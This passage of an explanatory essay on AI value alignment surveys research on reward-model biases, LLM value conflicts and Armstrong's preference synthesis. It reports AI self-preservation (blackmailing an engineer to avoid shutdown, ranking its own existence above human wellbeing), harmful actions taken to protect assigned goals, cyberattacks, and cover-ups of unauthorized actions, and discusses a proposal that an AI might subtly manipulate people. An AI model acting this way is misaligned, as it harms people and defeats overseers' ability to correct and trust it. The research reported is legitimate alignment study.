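The same difference appears in the underlying language models, including versions that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. To measure it, the team inverted the mathematics of RLHF. If training on a reward r multiplies an answer's probability by e^(βr), then the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one model into the other. But the raw logarithm gives too much weight to very unlikely tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meaningless token has a probability of one in a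 billion in one model and one in ten million in the other. Its logarithm is 4.6, higher than the 3.4 for "Freedom" rising from 2% to 60%, even though both models would almost never produce the token. The team therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" a score of about 1.05 and the meaningless token a score near zero.

By this measure, "Freedom" gained more than any other word from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" lost more than any other except a formatting mark. "Freedom" also came out ahead of "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the team compared, and the gap mostly grew with model size. These model families date from 2024, so the particular leanings may be out of date, but the growth with size gives no reason to think larger models lack them.

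### How far more ratings help

The open reward models differ in more than their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, narrowed for a while, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, before it had closed. The raters' comparisons also changed how the models scored some words. The Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama-based model's score for "families" rose and its score for "accuracy" fell.

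The team then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to offset it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either of the others. Another group's reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that group used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text. These experiments tracked only agency and communion. A reward model may have dozens of other leanings, and nobody has measured how many comparisons it would take to correct each one.

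Some of what a proxy inherits does not come from the people whose judgments trained it. The makers of the care home's system collected several thousand answers from relatives and nurses, far fewer than 100,000. If they trained two systems on those same answers but started from different companies' models, one might lean toward letting the resident walk in the garden and the other toward keeping her among her friends. Nobody has tested whether leanings in one-word answers carry over to decisions like that. People wrote the text that the leanings come from, but nobody at the care home chose those people or knows who they were.

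### A prejudice nobody voted for

In 2025, Christian and colleagues examined reward models' scores for every token and found that the models systematically gave low scores to references to gay people, Black people and Jews. In a small Gemma-based model, "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, close to "killers" and "ransomware".

The researchers suspect that the low scores for these groups' names are a side effect of training for harmlessness. Raters reject hateful answers, which often mention these groups, so training may attach low scores to their names. In that case, the raters' disapproval of prejudice would have produced scores that look prejudiced. The word "pathologist" had the same score as "blacks", so a low score for a strange one-word answer doesn't necessarily reflect contempt. But a chatbot trained on such scores could still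 learn to avoid mentioning these groups, or to treat any mention of them as a problem.

The reward models' rankings broadly matched those of volunteers on EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of things that have Wikipedia pages. The scores therefore contain information about what people value. But the volunteers are not a representative sample of any population, and agreement with them cannot show that a ranking is free of prejudice. The models also gave higher scores to more common tokens, a bias that hardly anyone would defend.

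The models' scores also depended on how the question was framed. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, the scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing ever, they distinguished more finely among negative words. People's judgments show similar framing effects. The models may have picked up this effect from people, but the resemblance alone does not establish where it came from.

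### Twelve pairs of opposed values

Rankings of words do not reveal what a model does when two values favor different options. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested this using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighboring values have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The researchers took twelve pairs from the two main oppositions:

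| Values on one side | Values on the other side | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Security, conformity, tradition | 8 |
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) | Power, achievement | 4 |

The pairing of hedonism and security was left out because hedonism conflicts mainly with conformity and tradition. The dispute about the garden door is a conflict between self-direction and security.

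For each pair, the team wrote three situations, from public, professional and personal life. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned these into 1,440 questions for ten language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o also rated how strongly each answer expressed a value, from 1 to 6. Its ratings agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

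The models first filled in a standard questionnaire that asks about values one at a time, but their priorities changed when they had to resolve concrete conflicts. Benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models, while conformity lost priority in nine and universalism in eight. So in particular cases, the models gave less weight to equal treatment for everyone and more to the people nearby than they had in the questionnaire. The 36 situations used may explain some of that shift, since a story can make tradition look wiser than a line in a questionnaire does.

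Assigning a role changed the answers much more. In a case about government surveillance, for example, a model might have to argue as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. Across ten models and ten values, the answers moved in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations, and answers from opposing roles differed by 2.46 points on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a particular value as supreme, that value came first in all 20 tests, even when it was power or hedonism, which both models normally ranked near the bottom.

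Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's values are not a fixed trait. They describe a model as containing a distribution of human values, from which the context selects. But an assistant's job includes arguing the side it is given, and a nurse can do the same in a training exercise without changing her mind. Tests that assign models a role show that the models know what each value recommends, which there was little reason to doubt. They provide little evidence about which values the models would act on without instructions.

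The tests in which models resisted the prompt are better evidence that they hold a value. When the researchers invited criticism of each value, all ten models criticized six of the values, including achievement and tradition, but no model's answers about self-direction or universalism turned negative on average. Answers about power and conformity stayed slightly negative on average even when the researchers asked for praise.

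Yet values that withstood criticism did not always take priority when the models had to act. In another test, the researchers told the models that any delay would cause a systemic failure and demanded an immediate choice. In all ten models, security gained priority and hedonism lost it. Tradition had gained priority in every model when the conflicts became concrete, but under pressure it lost priority in nine. Self-direction also tended to lose priority, although every model had defended it as a principle. A care-home system with the same pattern would endorse a resident's freedom in principle but lock the door when told that the situation was urgent.

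Each of these conflicts involved two values and a single exchange, and the same model wrote the questions and graded the answers. A real evening at the care home would involve several values at once and depend on what happened the evening before.

### Reading a conflict from activations

When two values conflict, a model's answer shows only which one prevailed. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for signs of the conflict in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and wrote 379 requests that each put two of ten values in tension. One request asks for a glowing review of a cousin's café that the user has never visited, which sets honesty against helpfulness. Another asks how to knock down a wasp nest above the front door, which sets harmlessness against helpfulness. The researchers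 often told the model which value to put first, then reversed the instruction and kept the request the same. Another language model rated how well each reply preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two ratings served as the outcome.

The method works in three steps:

- For each pair of values, it finds the direction in the activations that best predicts the outcome.
- It finds one axis that all these directions roughly share.
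- It gives each value a position on that axis, so that the differences between positions reproduce the directions as closely as possible.

The positions then allow predictions about conflicts that were not used to estimate them. For example, with invented numbers, if honesty lies 0.5 above helpfulness and privacy lies 0.3 above it, honesty must lie 0.2 above privacy. The prediction multiplies this difference by the model's activation along the axis, which changes with each request, so either honesty or privacy can win.

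The researchers measured accuracy by how often the method gave a higher rank to a reply that favored one value than to a reply that did not, so 0.5 is chance. For conflicts it had never seen, it averaged between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. With examples of the conflict in question, it could predict whether a Qwen model would violate the stated priority before the model wrote anything, scoring 0.79 to 0.88. A program that read only the text of the request and the instruction scored 0.68 to 0.70.

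Che and Wu also changed the activations directly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing them one way and then the other along the predicted direction moved the outcome by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 points for random directions. The activations therefore affect the model's choice rather than just correlating with it. This is stronger evidence than any self-report by a model about its priorities, though it comes from one layer of one small model.

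The method did worst when two protective values, such as honesty and privacy, conflicted. When it inferred that conflict from a smaller set of relations, it got the order wrong in 88% of resampled datasets for the largest Qwen model and 85% for Mistral. The shared axis seems mainly to contrast doing what the user wants with holding back. In the Qwen models, 81% of replies in the original ten kinds of conflict had a clear winner, compared with 46% in the six additional conflicts between protective values. In replies without a clear winner, the models may have found ways to respect both values, or the grader may have been unable to tell which one won.

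The garden door sets the resident's own choice against her wellbeing, and Che and Wu could predict the outcome of that kind of conflict fairly well. The resident who asks why her dead sister hasn't visited is a harder case for their method, because honesty conflicts with her wellbeing. Even where the method works, it predicts only which value wins. It does not show whether the losing value still has any influence, as concern for the resident's wellbeing does on the nurse who opens the door and then keeps looking out of the window.

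### One ranking, many answers

The instability that Zhang and colleagues found seems to contradict *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reports that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. Mazeika's team described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of these outcomes and presented each pair in both orders.

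To turn the choices into utilities, they used a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each outcome an average utility and a variance, which measures how much that utility wobbles:

Probability that X beats Y = Φ((average of X − average of Y) / √(variance of X + variance of Y))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If X's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose X 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices fit a single ranking.

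Larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled trios formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Those values were sometimes alarming, and in some cases a model placed its own existence above human wellbeing.

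Other researchers doubt that such answers are stable. Christian and colleagues note the disagreement and cite *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell on cultural values in language models. Much of this dispute concerns two different properties. The forced-choice test measures whether answers fit together when the format stays the same, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether answers stay the same when the situation changes. Answers can have the first property without the second. For example, someone could rank twenty restaurants without contradiction on Monday and do so again on Friday in a different order.

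The forced-choice test can also make preferences look tidier than they are. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders gives 50%, which counts as indifference. The test also allows only two answers, so researchers cannot tell whether the model finds the options equally good or does not rank them. They could separate those cases by making one option slightly better, as in the small-improvement argument.

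One model seems to have had a stable ranking but unstable behavior. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked Qwen2.5-32B which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. A single scale of importance matched 99% of its choices between goals, and a single scale of severity matched 98% of its choices between harms. They then gave the model dilemmas in which it could protect a goal only by doing harm. The goal's importance and the harm's severity, added together, explained over half of the variation in its choices on held-out dilemmas. When they put the dilemmas into a fictional story, the model leaned more toward refusing, but the dilemmas stayed in roughly the same order of risk.

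In one setting, the model's one-letter choice almost perfectly predicted the action it then took with a software tool. But the overall rate of harmful actions depended heavily on the format. It rose when the model had to respond with a tool rather than in words, and fell when the model had to discover the dilemma by searching a mailbox. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two factors, the chance that the model reaches either outcome and the chance that an outcome it reaches is harmful. A model that reaches an outcome every time and does harm in 10% of cases has the same rate as one that reaches an outcome in 20% of cases and does harm in half of them. But the second model would be much more dangerous than the first if someone improved its ability to search a mailbox. In these tests, a low rate mostly meant that the model had reached neither outcome, and much less often that it had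 refused.

A forced-choice test can reveal an order of priorities that predicts some of a model's behavior. By itself, the test cannot show how often the model will act on that order, or whether it would give up anything to do so.

### Whether trained values carry over

A system that acted on a value only in situations resembling its training would not be much use, since the care home will always produce new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, using fictional dilemmas in which the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly. In one of them, an AI finds out about an engineer's affair and can use it as blackmail to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

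| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that do the right thing | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of an AI doing the right thing in a nearly identical situation had little effect. Training on conversations in which the AI advised people worked much better, although the AI faced no dilemma itself and used no tools in them. About 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved the same result as roughly 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. The last row suggests that the quality of the reasons in the replies made the difference.

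The researchers think that Claude fell back on the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, because its safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

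The text a model learns from before alignment training can also change what it learns from that training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training and got different values, depending on which documents the models had learned from beforehand. This resembles the Llama and Gemma result, where the same training also affected two models differently.

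In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already had good tests for all ten problems, and developers cannot train against a problem that nobody has noticed.

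Lindsey (2026), also of Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Checking for such failures is also getting harder, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

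The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Their successes come mostly from older, mid-sized models and a few invented scenarios, and they say they cannot rule out harmful behavior their tests would miss. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of good values without fully applying it to itself. Some training clearly carries over, but nobody can yet predict how far.

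### Complexity, conflict and impurity

Trained models inherit much of the complexity of human values. Reward models' rankings of thousands of things broadly match volunteers' rankings, and language models can apply all ten of Schwartz's values to cases they have not seen before. The weight models give each value is less trustworthy, because it depends partly on which language model the developers started from. Most of the evidence concerns what models say or how they score answers, so it is stronger evidence that models have complex knowledge of values than that they have complex motives.

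Models inherit the conflicts between human values only in part. A language model can produce a good argument for either side of the garden door question, but its choice between them changes with its role and the urgency of the request. None of these experiments tested whether the losing value still has any influence after the choice is made. Researchers could test this by checking whether a system that has decided to open the door then does anything unprompted to keep the resident safe, such as turning on the path lights or asking a nurse to look in.

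Models also inherit impurities from their raters, and training can add others that the raters did not have. For example, the low scores for minority groups may have come from raters who were trying to prevent hatred. Anthropic's experiments show that developers can sharply reduce a fault they know about, so the faults most likely to remain are those nobody has thought to test for. The nurses' preference for quiet residents would be easy to miss because the same nurses would probably be checking the system.

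## Building a goal from people's partial preferences

When developers train a system on raters' choices, part of the resulting goal comes from the language model they started with, and nobody decided what that part should contain. Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more deliberate method, which collects the many small preferences people have when they picture a situation, then combines them by rules chosen in advance. He came to this plan after he and Sören Mindermann showed that an AI can't work out what people want just by watching what they do.

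### Five reasons to open a door

On dry evenings, the nurse at the care home opens the garden door for the resident. All of these explanations fit her behavior:

| What the nurse wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The resident's freedom, more than her safety | She picks the best option |
| The resident's safety, more than her freedom | She underestimates the risk of a fall |
| To keep the resident locked in | She always picks the option she likes least |
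| Nothing at all | She opens doors out of habit |
| To do exactly what she does | She picks the best option |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe what a person wants by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns the reward function into behavior and reflects the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function fit a person if p(R) matches what the person does. They prove in one line that any reward function can fit any behavior, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior. Watching the nurse therefore can't rule out any account of what she wants.

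Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every situation. The AI can't play safe either, because whatever it does, it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function.

Scientists also face data that fit many theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule leads to the wrong explanation here. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the nurse's behavior, and the last two in the table contain little else. A sensible explanation must also state how badly she misjudges falls, and when. Human biases involve many such details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

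The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of study have produced no simple formula for it. Their result about opposites is firmer. The third explanation reverses both what the nurse wants and how she chooses in the first, which takes only two minus signs and leaves her behavior unchanged. In any ordinary programming language, the two explanations are therefore about equally complex, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

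Yet people explain one another's behavior all the time, and they often agree on the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone. A language model has been trained on many explanations based on those assumptions and would probably produce a sensible one for the nurse. But its developers would still have to decide to trust the explanations people usually give, which is a normative assumption too. The theorem seems a smaller practical obstacle than it did in 2017, but it still means someone has to choose the assumptions.

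### Preferences inside a mental model

Armstrong's own normative assumption is that people's preferences lie in the comparisons they make in their heads. Two nurses who open the same door may be picturing different things, so information about their thoughts can help us choose between explanations that fit their behavior equally well. He acknowledges that nothing about the universe forces anyone to define preferences this way.

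His first formal definition of a partial preference, in *Partial preferences and models*, dates from March 2019. It splits the description of a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which they take for granted. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and this judgment:

For every background z in the normal range, the world (y⁺, z) is better than the world (y⁻, z).

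Someone deciding whether to run or walk home considers how tired they will be and whether they will arrive on time. Sweden's GDP is in the background and stays irrelevant unless something extraordinary happens to it. In the nurse's case, the door is in the foreground and the dry path is in the background.

Armstrong soon marked this definition as obsolete because it compares only two values. It can't express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks three smiles above two and two above one. In July 2019, *Toy model piece #1* replaced it with a preorder, a very general kind of ranking that may leave some worlds uncompared and even contain cycles. A preorder could express the preference for more smiles, but it also allowed many structures unlike anything in people's heads, and he needed a complicated calculation to turn it into a utility function.

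His version from that September, in *Toy model piece #4*, lies between the two. A partial preference is now a one-to-one map that turns each world it covers into a worse one. For smiles, the map removes one smile, and repeating it gives a chain of worlds with three smiles, two, one and none. For the nurse, the map changes the door from open to shut, and the chain has only two worlds, as in the original definition. A reader asked how to express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since the map can turn an apple into only one other fruit. Armstrong answered that he would treat it as two preferences.

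### Asking without persuading

People have very few preferences in mind at any moment. To find the others, Armstrong uses *one-step hypothetical preferences*, the reactions a person would have to a single short prompt, such as a friend's question or an item on the news. A prompt can be about something new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Each prompt has to be brief and the first the person receives in a given period, perhaps a week, because a long series of questions could change the person's values instead of revealing them. The AI would estimate most of these reactions without asking the person.

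Some prompts call up more than one preference. Armstrong's example is the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where ten firefighters could go in to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10% risk that all of them will die. He doubts that the relic is genuine, but he values its history and cares about the people who would miss it. He treats the risk as equivalent to one certain death. He also considers that firefighters accept danger as part of their job, and that they are probably young. He decides against sending them in, but says he would change his mind if the risk were lower.

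Armstrong calls this a *composite* preference. It combines many partial preferences using further preferences about how to reason, so he wouldn't record the verdict itself as a partial preference. Someone who thought only "no object is worth a life" would have a simple preference. The son's view of the garden door may be simple in this way, while the nurse's is probably composite.

Armstrong expects people's answers to contradict one another, depending on how the questions are worded and when they are asked. When a reader asked whether the questions would reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, Armstrong said a bit of both. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that people rated identical exchanges very differently, would remove some of these answers as noise. Armstrong would keep them because he thinks the pattern of contradictions contains information. Another commenter doubted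 that the mind contains preferences and suspected that people use the word for patterns in their behavior. If so, looking inside the mind would not get around the theorem.

### From comparisons to one score

Armstrong's plan produces a utility function for one person at one time. Combining several people's functions is a separate problem, and he suggests little more than a weighted sum for it. The following example covers only the nurse and uses invented numbers.

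The AI first collects her estimated answers and groups those that concern the same thing. Suppose it finds three groups: the resident's freedom, safety, and low demands on the staff. It then extends each group to score every option by that group's criterion alone. In Armstrong's example, a fear of being mugged becomes a general dislike of pain, violence and theft. Next it normalizes the groups to a common scale, here from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Finally, it multiplies each score by how strongly she feels about that group's concern and adds up the results for each option.

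| | Weight | Lounge, door locked | Walk with a nurse | Walk alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safety | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Few demands on staff | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 7 | 6 | 5.2 |

The lounge scores highest only because the nurse likes undemanding residents. Without that preference, the lounge would score 5 and the escorted walk 6.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. *Toy model piece #2* examines a scale that sets each preference's average to 0 and its maximum to 1. Suppose there are eleven possible evenings. A preference for a single favorite scores that evening 1 and the others −0.1, while a preference against a single horror scores that evening −10 and the others 1. The preference against the horror has ten times the influence of the preference for the favorite. Armstrong thinks this is acceptable, even desirable, because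 the stronger preference rules out only one evening.

Adding also fails when comparisons overlap. Suppose the nurse prefers the escorted walk to the walk alone by 1 point, and the walk alone to the lounge by 1 point. These answers imply that she prefers the escorted walk to the lounge by 2 points, but when asked directly, she says 1. Armstrong's later method assigns the scores that minimize the sum of squared errors across her answers. It puts each option two thirds of a point above the next, so the escorted walk leads the lounge by 4/3. If she instead preferred the lounge to the escorted walk by 1 point, her preferences would form a circle, and the method would give all three options the same score. Conflicting preferences within one person can therefore cancel out, as conflicts between raters did in the reward model.

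Readers of *Toy model piece #1* found further problems. The model gave each chain of ranked worlds evenly spaced scores centered on zero, so four worlds scored −3, −1, 1 and 3, and three worlds scored −2, 0 and 2. Suppose the nurse has ranked four garden evenings and three lounge evenings, but has never compared the two kinds. The best garden evening beats the best lounge evening by 3 to 2. Now split the worst lounge evening into three versions that differ by the position of one atom, and suppose she very slightly prefers one to the next. The lounge chain now has five members, so its best evening scores 4 and beats the best garden evening. Armstrong replied that such tiny differences belong in a separate preference with a very low weight. That works if the AI can tell which differences are tiny, which is the same judgment the Borda count required for near-duplicate answers.

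Another reader objected that each preference covers one feature and can't account for the others. Centering every chain on zero also makes a set of wonderful worlds score the same on average as a set of terrible ones. Armstrong answered that these preferences are only pieces of the total, and that a further one can rank extreme poverty below having enough. That is fair, but the result then depends on whether somebody thinks to ask. The nurse would let the resident out on a dry evening, but on an icy one only if a colleague walked beside her. Separate questions about ice and company wouldn't reveal that the resident needs company only when there is ice.

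People don't have utility functions, but Armstrong builds one from their partial preferences for practical reasons. Utility functions seem more stable than other goals in a system that can modify itself, and are easier to transfer to new situations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against this approach, saying that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. The son couldn't rank the locked-door years against the garden years, but a utility function would assign a number to each, which would erase the gap in his preferences.

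### Preferences about preferences

Most of the nurses would be ashamed to learn that they favor quiet residents. Armstrong calls such an attitude a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have, and uses meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of other preferences. If the nurse's wish not to favor quiet residents has a weight of 3, it cuts the weight of that bias from 2 in the table to zero, the lowest a weight can go. The escorted walk then wins by 6 to 5.

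But meta-preferences conflict too. The nurse may also believe, with a weight of 1, that the staff's workload deserves some consideration because tired nurses make mistakes. Armstrong would combine the two meta-preferences before applying them, for a net reduction of 2, and the escorted walk would still win. If the AI instead applied them one at a time, starting with the shame, the weight would fall to zero and then rise to 1, and the lounge and the escorted walk would tie at 6.

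People can also have preferences about the method itself. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies his plan to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs, and gives it a preference for reducing each weight by the standard deviation of the answers used to set it. Suppose the nurse gives safety a weight of 8 when she has just been thinking about last spring's fall and 2 otherwise, while her weight for freedom varies only between 3.5 and 4.5. If both values are equally common in each case, subtracting the standard deviation lowers safety from its average of 5 to 2, and freedom from 4 to 3.5. With the liking for quiet residents gone, walking alone now scores highest at 3.5, ahead of the escorted walk at 3.35 and the lounge at 2.

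Armstrong softens this effect by giving the standard method a default weight. If the standard method and the nurse's preferred one count equally, the escorted walk wins again, scoring about 4.7 to 3.75 for the walk alone. But the designers choose that default, and they have to decide whether a fear that comes and goes is noise or sometimes an accurate perception of a real danger. In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong proposes explicitly using the person's own reasoning to settle contradictions, again through one-step hypotheticals. The nurse could then decide how much weight her fear should get, although her answer might depend on when she was asked, too.

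Some conflicts survive as compromises. Armstrong thinks preferences are rarely opposed in every respect, so even an altruist with murderous urges might combine charity work with violent online games. The escorted walk is one such compromise. But as with Byrnes's concept of flourishing, the finished score contains no separate concern for safety that would make the system keep checking on the resident.

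Impurities survive if the person endorses them or doesn't object to them strongly enough. The procedure corrects mistakes of fact. If the nurse favored quiet residents because she wrongly believed that they recovered faster, the AI would give weight to recovery and drop the preference for quiet. But the procedure doesn't correct bad values, and Armstrong says that a bigoted or selfish person will get a bigoted or selfish utility function. A relative who has no qualms about protecting an inheritance would keep that preference at full weight. Armstrong has suggested removing preferences for harming others before combining different people's functions, but that would be the designers' decision and might overrule the people concerned.

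The hardest meta-preference to include is the common wish not to have a machine tell us what we want. Armstrong expects people to reject almost any utility function an AI presents as theirs. He suggests involving people in building it, and says that if the function is fairly safe, we might even want the AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people object and change their minds, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. The commenter's approach seems better, because Armstrong keeps his questions short to stop the AI from shaping people's values, and manipulating people afterwards would defeat that purpose.

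### A garden in a headset

Suppose the care home gets a headset that gives a resident in the lounge a virtual walk in the garden. It is perfectly safe, so it gets 5 points for safety. If the AI decides that a virtual walk involves no freedom, the headset's total is 5 and the escorted walk still wins with 6. If the AI treats a virtual walk as half a real one, the headset gets 2 more points and wins with 7. The headset wins whenever the AI counts a virtual walk as more than a quarter of a real one.

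Armstrong's sorting robot has the same problem when purple cubes arrive. It could ignore them, treat each as partly a red cube, or sort them into new bins. He says the choice depends on how machine learning extends concepts, on the designers' defaults and on the robot's meta-preferences.

He suggests two remedies. The first is to look at what usually goes with a concept. People who want "natural" products often want them to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those qualities are easier to recognize in unfamiliar products. A garden likewise usually comes with fresh air, plants to touch and the chance to wander off, and the headset provides none of these. The second is for the AI to be cautious, giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations and slightly penalizing ambiguous ones. A penalty of more than 1 point would stop the half-counted headset from winning.

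A reader of the plan doubted that this would be enough. They valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and they thought standard machine learning could not extend that preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this yet, but he thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage, where the AI connects the words in people's heads to things in the world.

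He later studied this problem separately, under the name *concept extrapolation*. In a 2022 interview on AXRP, he discussed how an AI might extend "mass" after learning special relativity, or "hot dog" after seeing a new combination of sausage and bread. The interview also covered whether there is only one correct way to extend a concept. Physics can help us decide how to extend "mass", but whether using a headset counts as going outside depends on what the resident wanted from the garden.

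### Values with a doubtful origin

A faithful synthesis of people's preferences might still be the wrong goal. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) warn that, given humanity's moral record, an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They draw on *evolutionary debunking arguments*, according to which our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without tracking moral truth.

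Dale and Saad explain the idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

Some debunking arguments attack only particular values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution or the favoring of our own species. Others attack all moral values at once. If those are right, telling an AI to follow the true moral theory doesn't avoid the problem, because our judgment that it should do so is also a product of evolution. Dale and Saad consider the sweeping versions the least plausible, since we should perhaps reject such an argument rather than so many of our beliefs. They also point out that an AI might change its values because it found a debunking argument convincing,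 even if the argument was unsound.

Under Armstrong's procedure, such an argument would affect the AI only as far as it affects the person. Suppose the nurse learns that a liking for grateful people probably evolved because it was useful in small groups. The AI lowers the weight of values with that kind of history only if she wants to drop them. But her love for her own children was also an evolutionary advantage, and few people would want an AI to discount that. An evolutionary origin is a reason to reexamine a value, but it doesn't by itself show whether we would keep it. Dale and Saad favor a parliamentary approach, in which different moral views would share influence. That would count somewhat against a prejudice even if the person who holds it doesn't mind it.

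### Needed, and perhaps sufficient

Armstrong holds that safe AI needs at least a simplified version of human preferences, and that this is enough for many purposes. He directs the first claim at researchers who hope to do without one by building an AI that has little impact on the world or accepts correction.

He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on colored lights, and nobody remembers whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Anyone would call the war high-impact, but under a utility function that treats a yellow light as the worst thing imaginable, the war is the low-impact choice. Every action changes something, even if only the air currents in the room, so a definition of low impact has to include some information about what people care about.

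One critic replied that nobody would consider the yellow-light function reasonable, and that researchers often make progress on problems that are impossible in full generality. The critic thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not confidence that the chance of failure was below one in a billion. Another critic argued that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly, and that a measure of impact should be based on how an action changes what can still be achieved. Armstrong agreed that the function was unreasonable and said this was his point, because a definition of "reasonable" already contains some information about human values. He seems right, but an AI that has learned ordinary human concepts may already have the information it needs without an explicit synthesis.

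His second claim is that people disagree far less about what a low-impact AI should avoid than about morality, so what it should avoid should be easier to describe. As part of the same claim, he argues that even a poor approximation of the full utility function would rule out most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain, but nearly everyone's partial preferences reject total loneliness. If it is obvious to us that people reject this, it should be obvious to a very intelligent AI.

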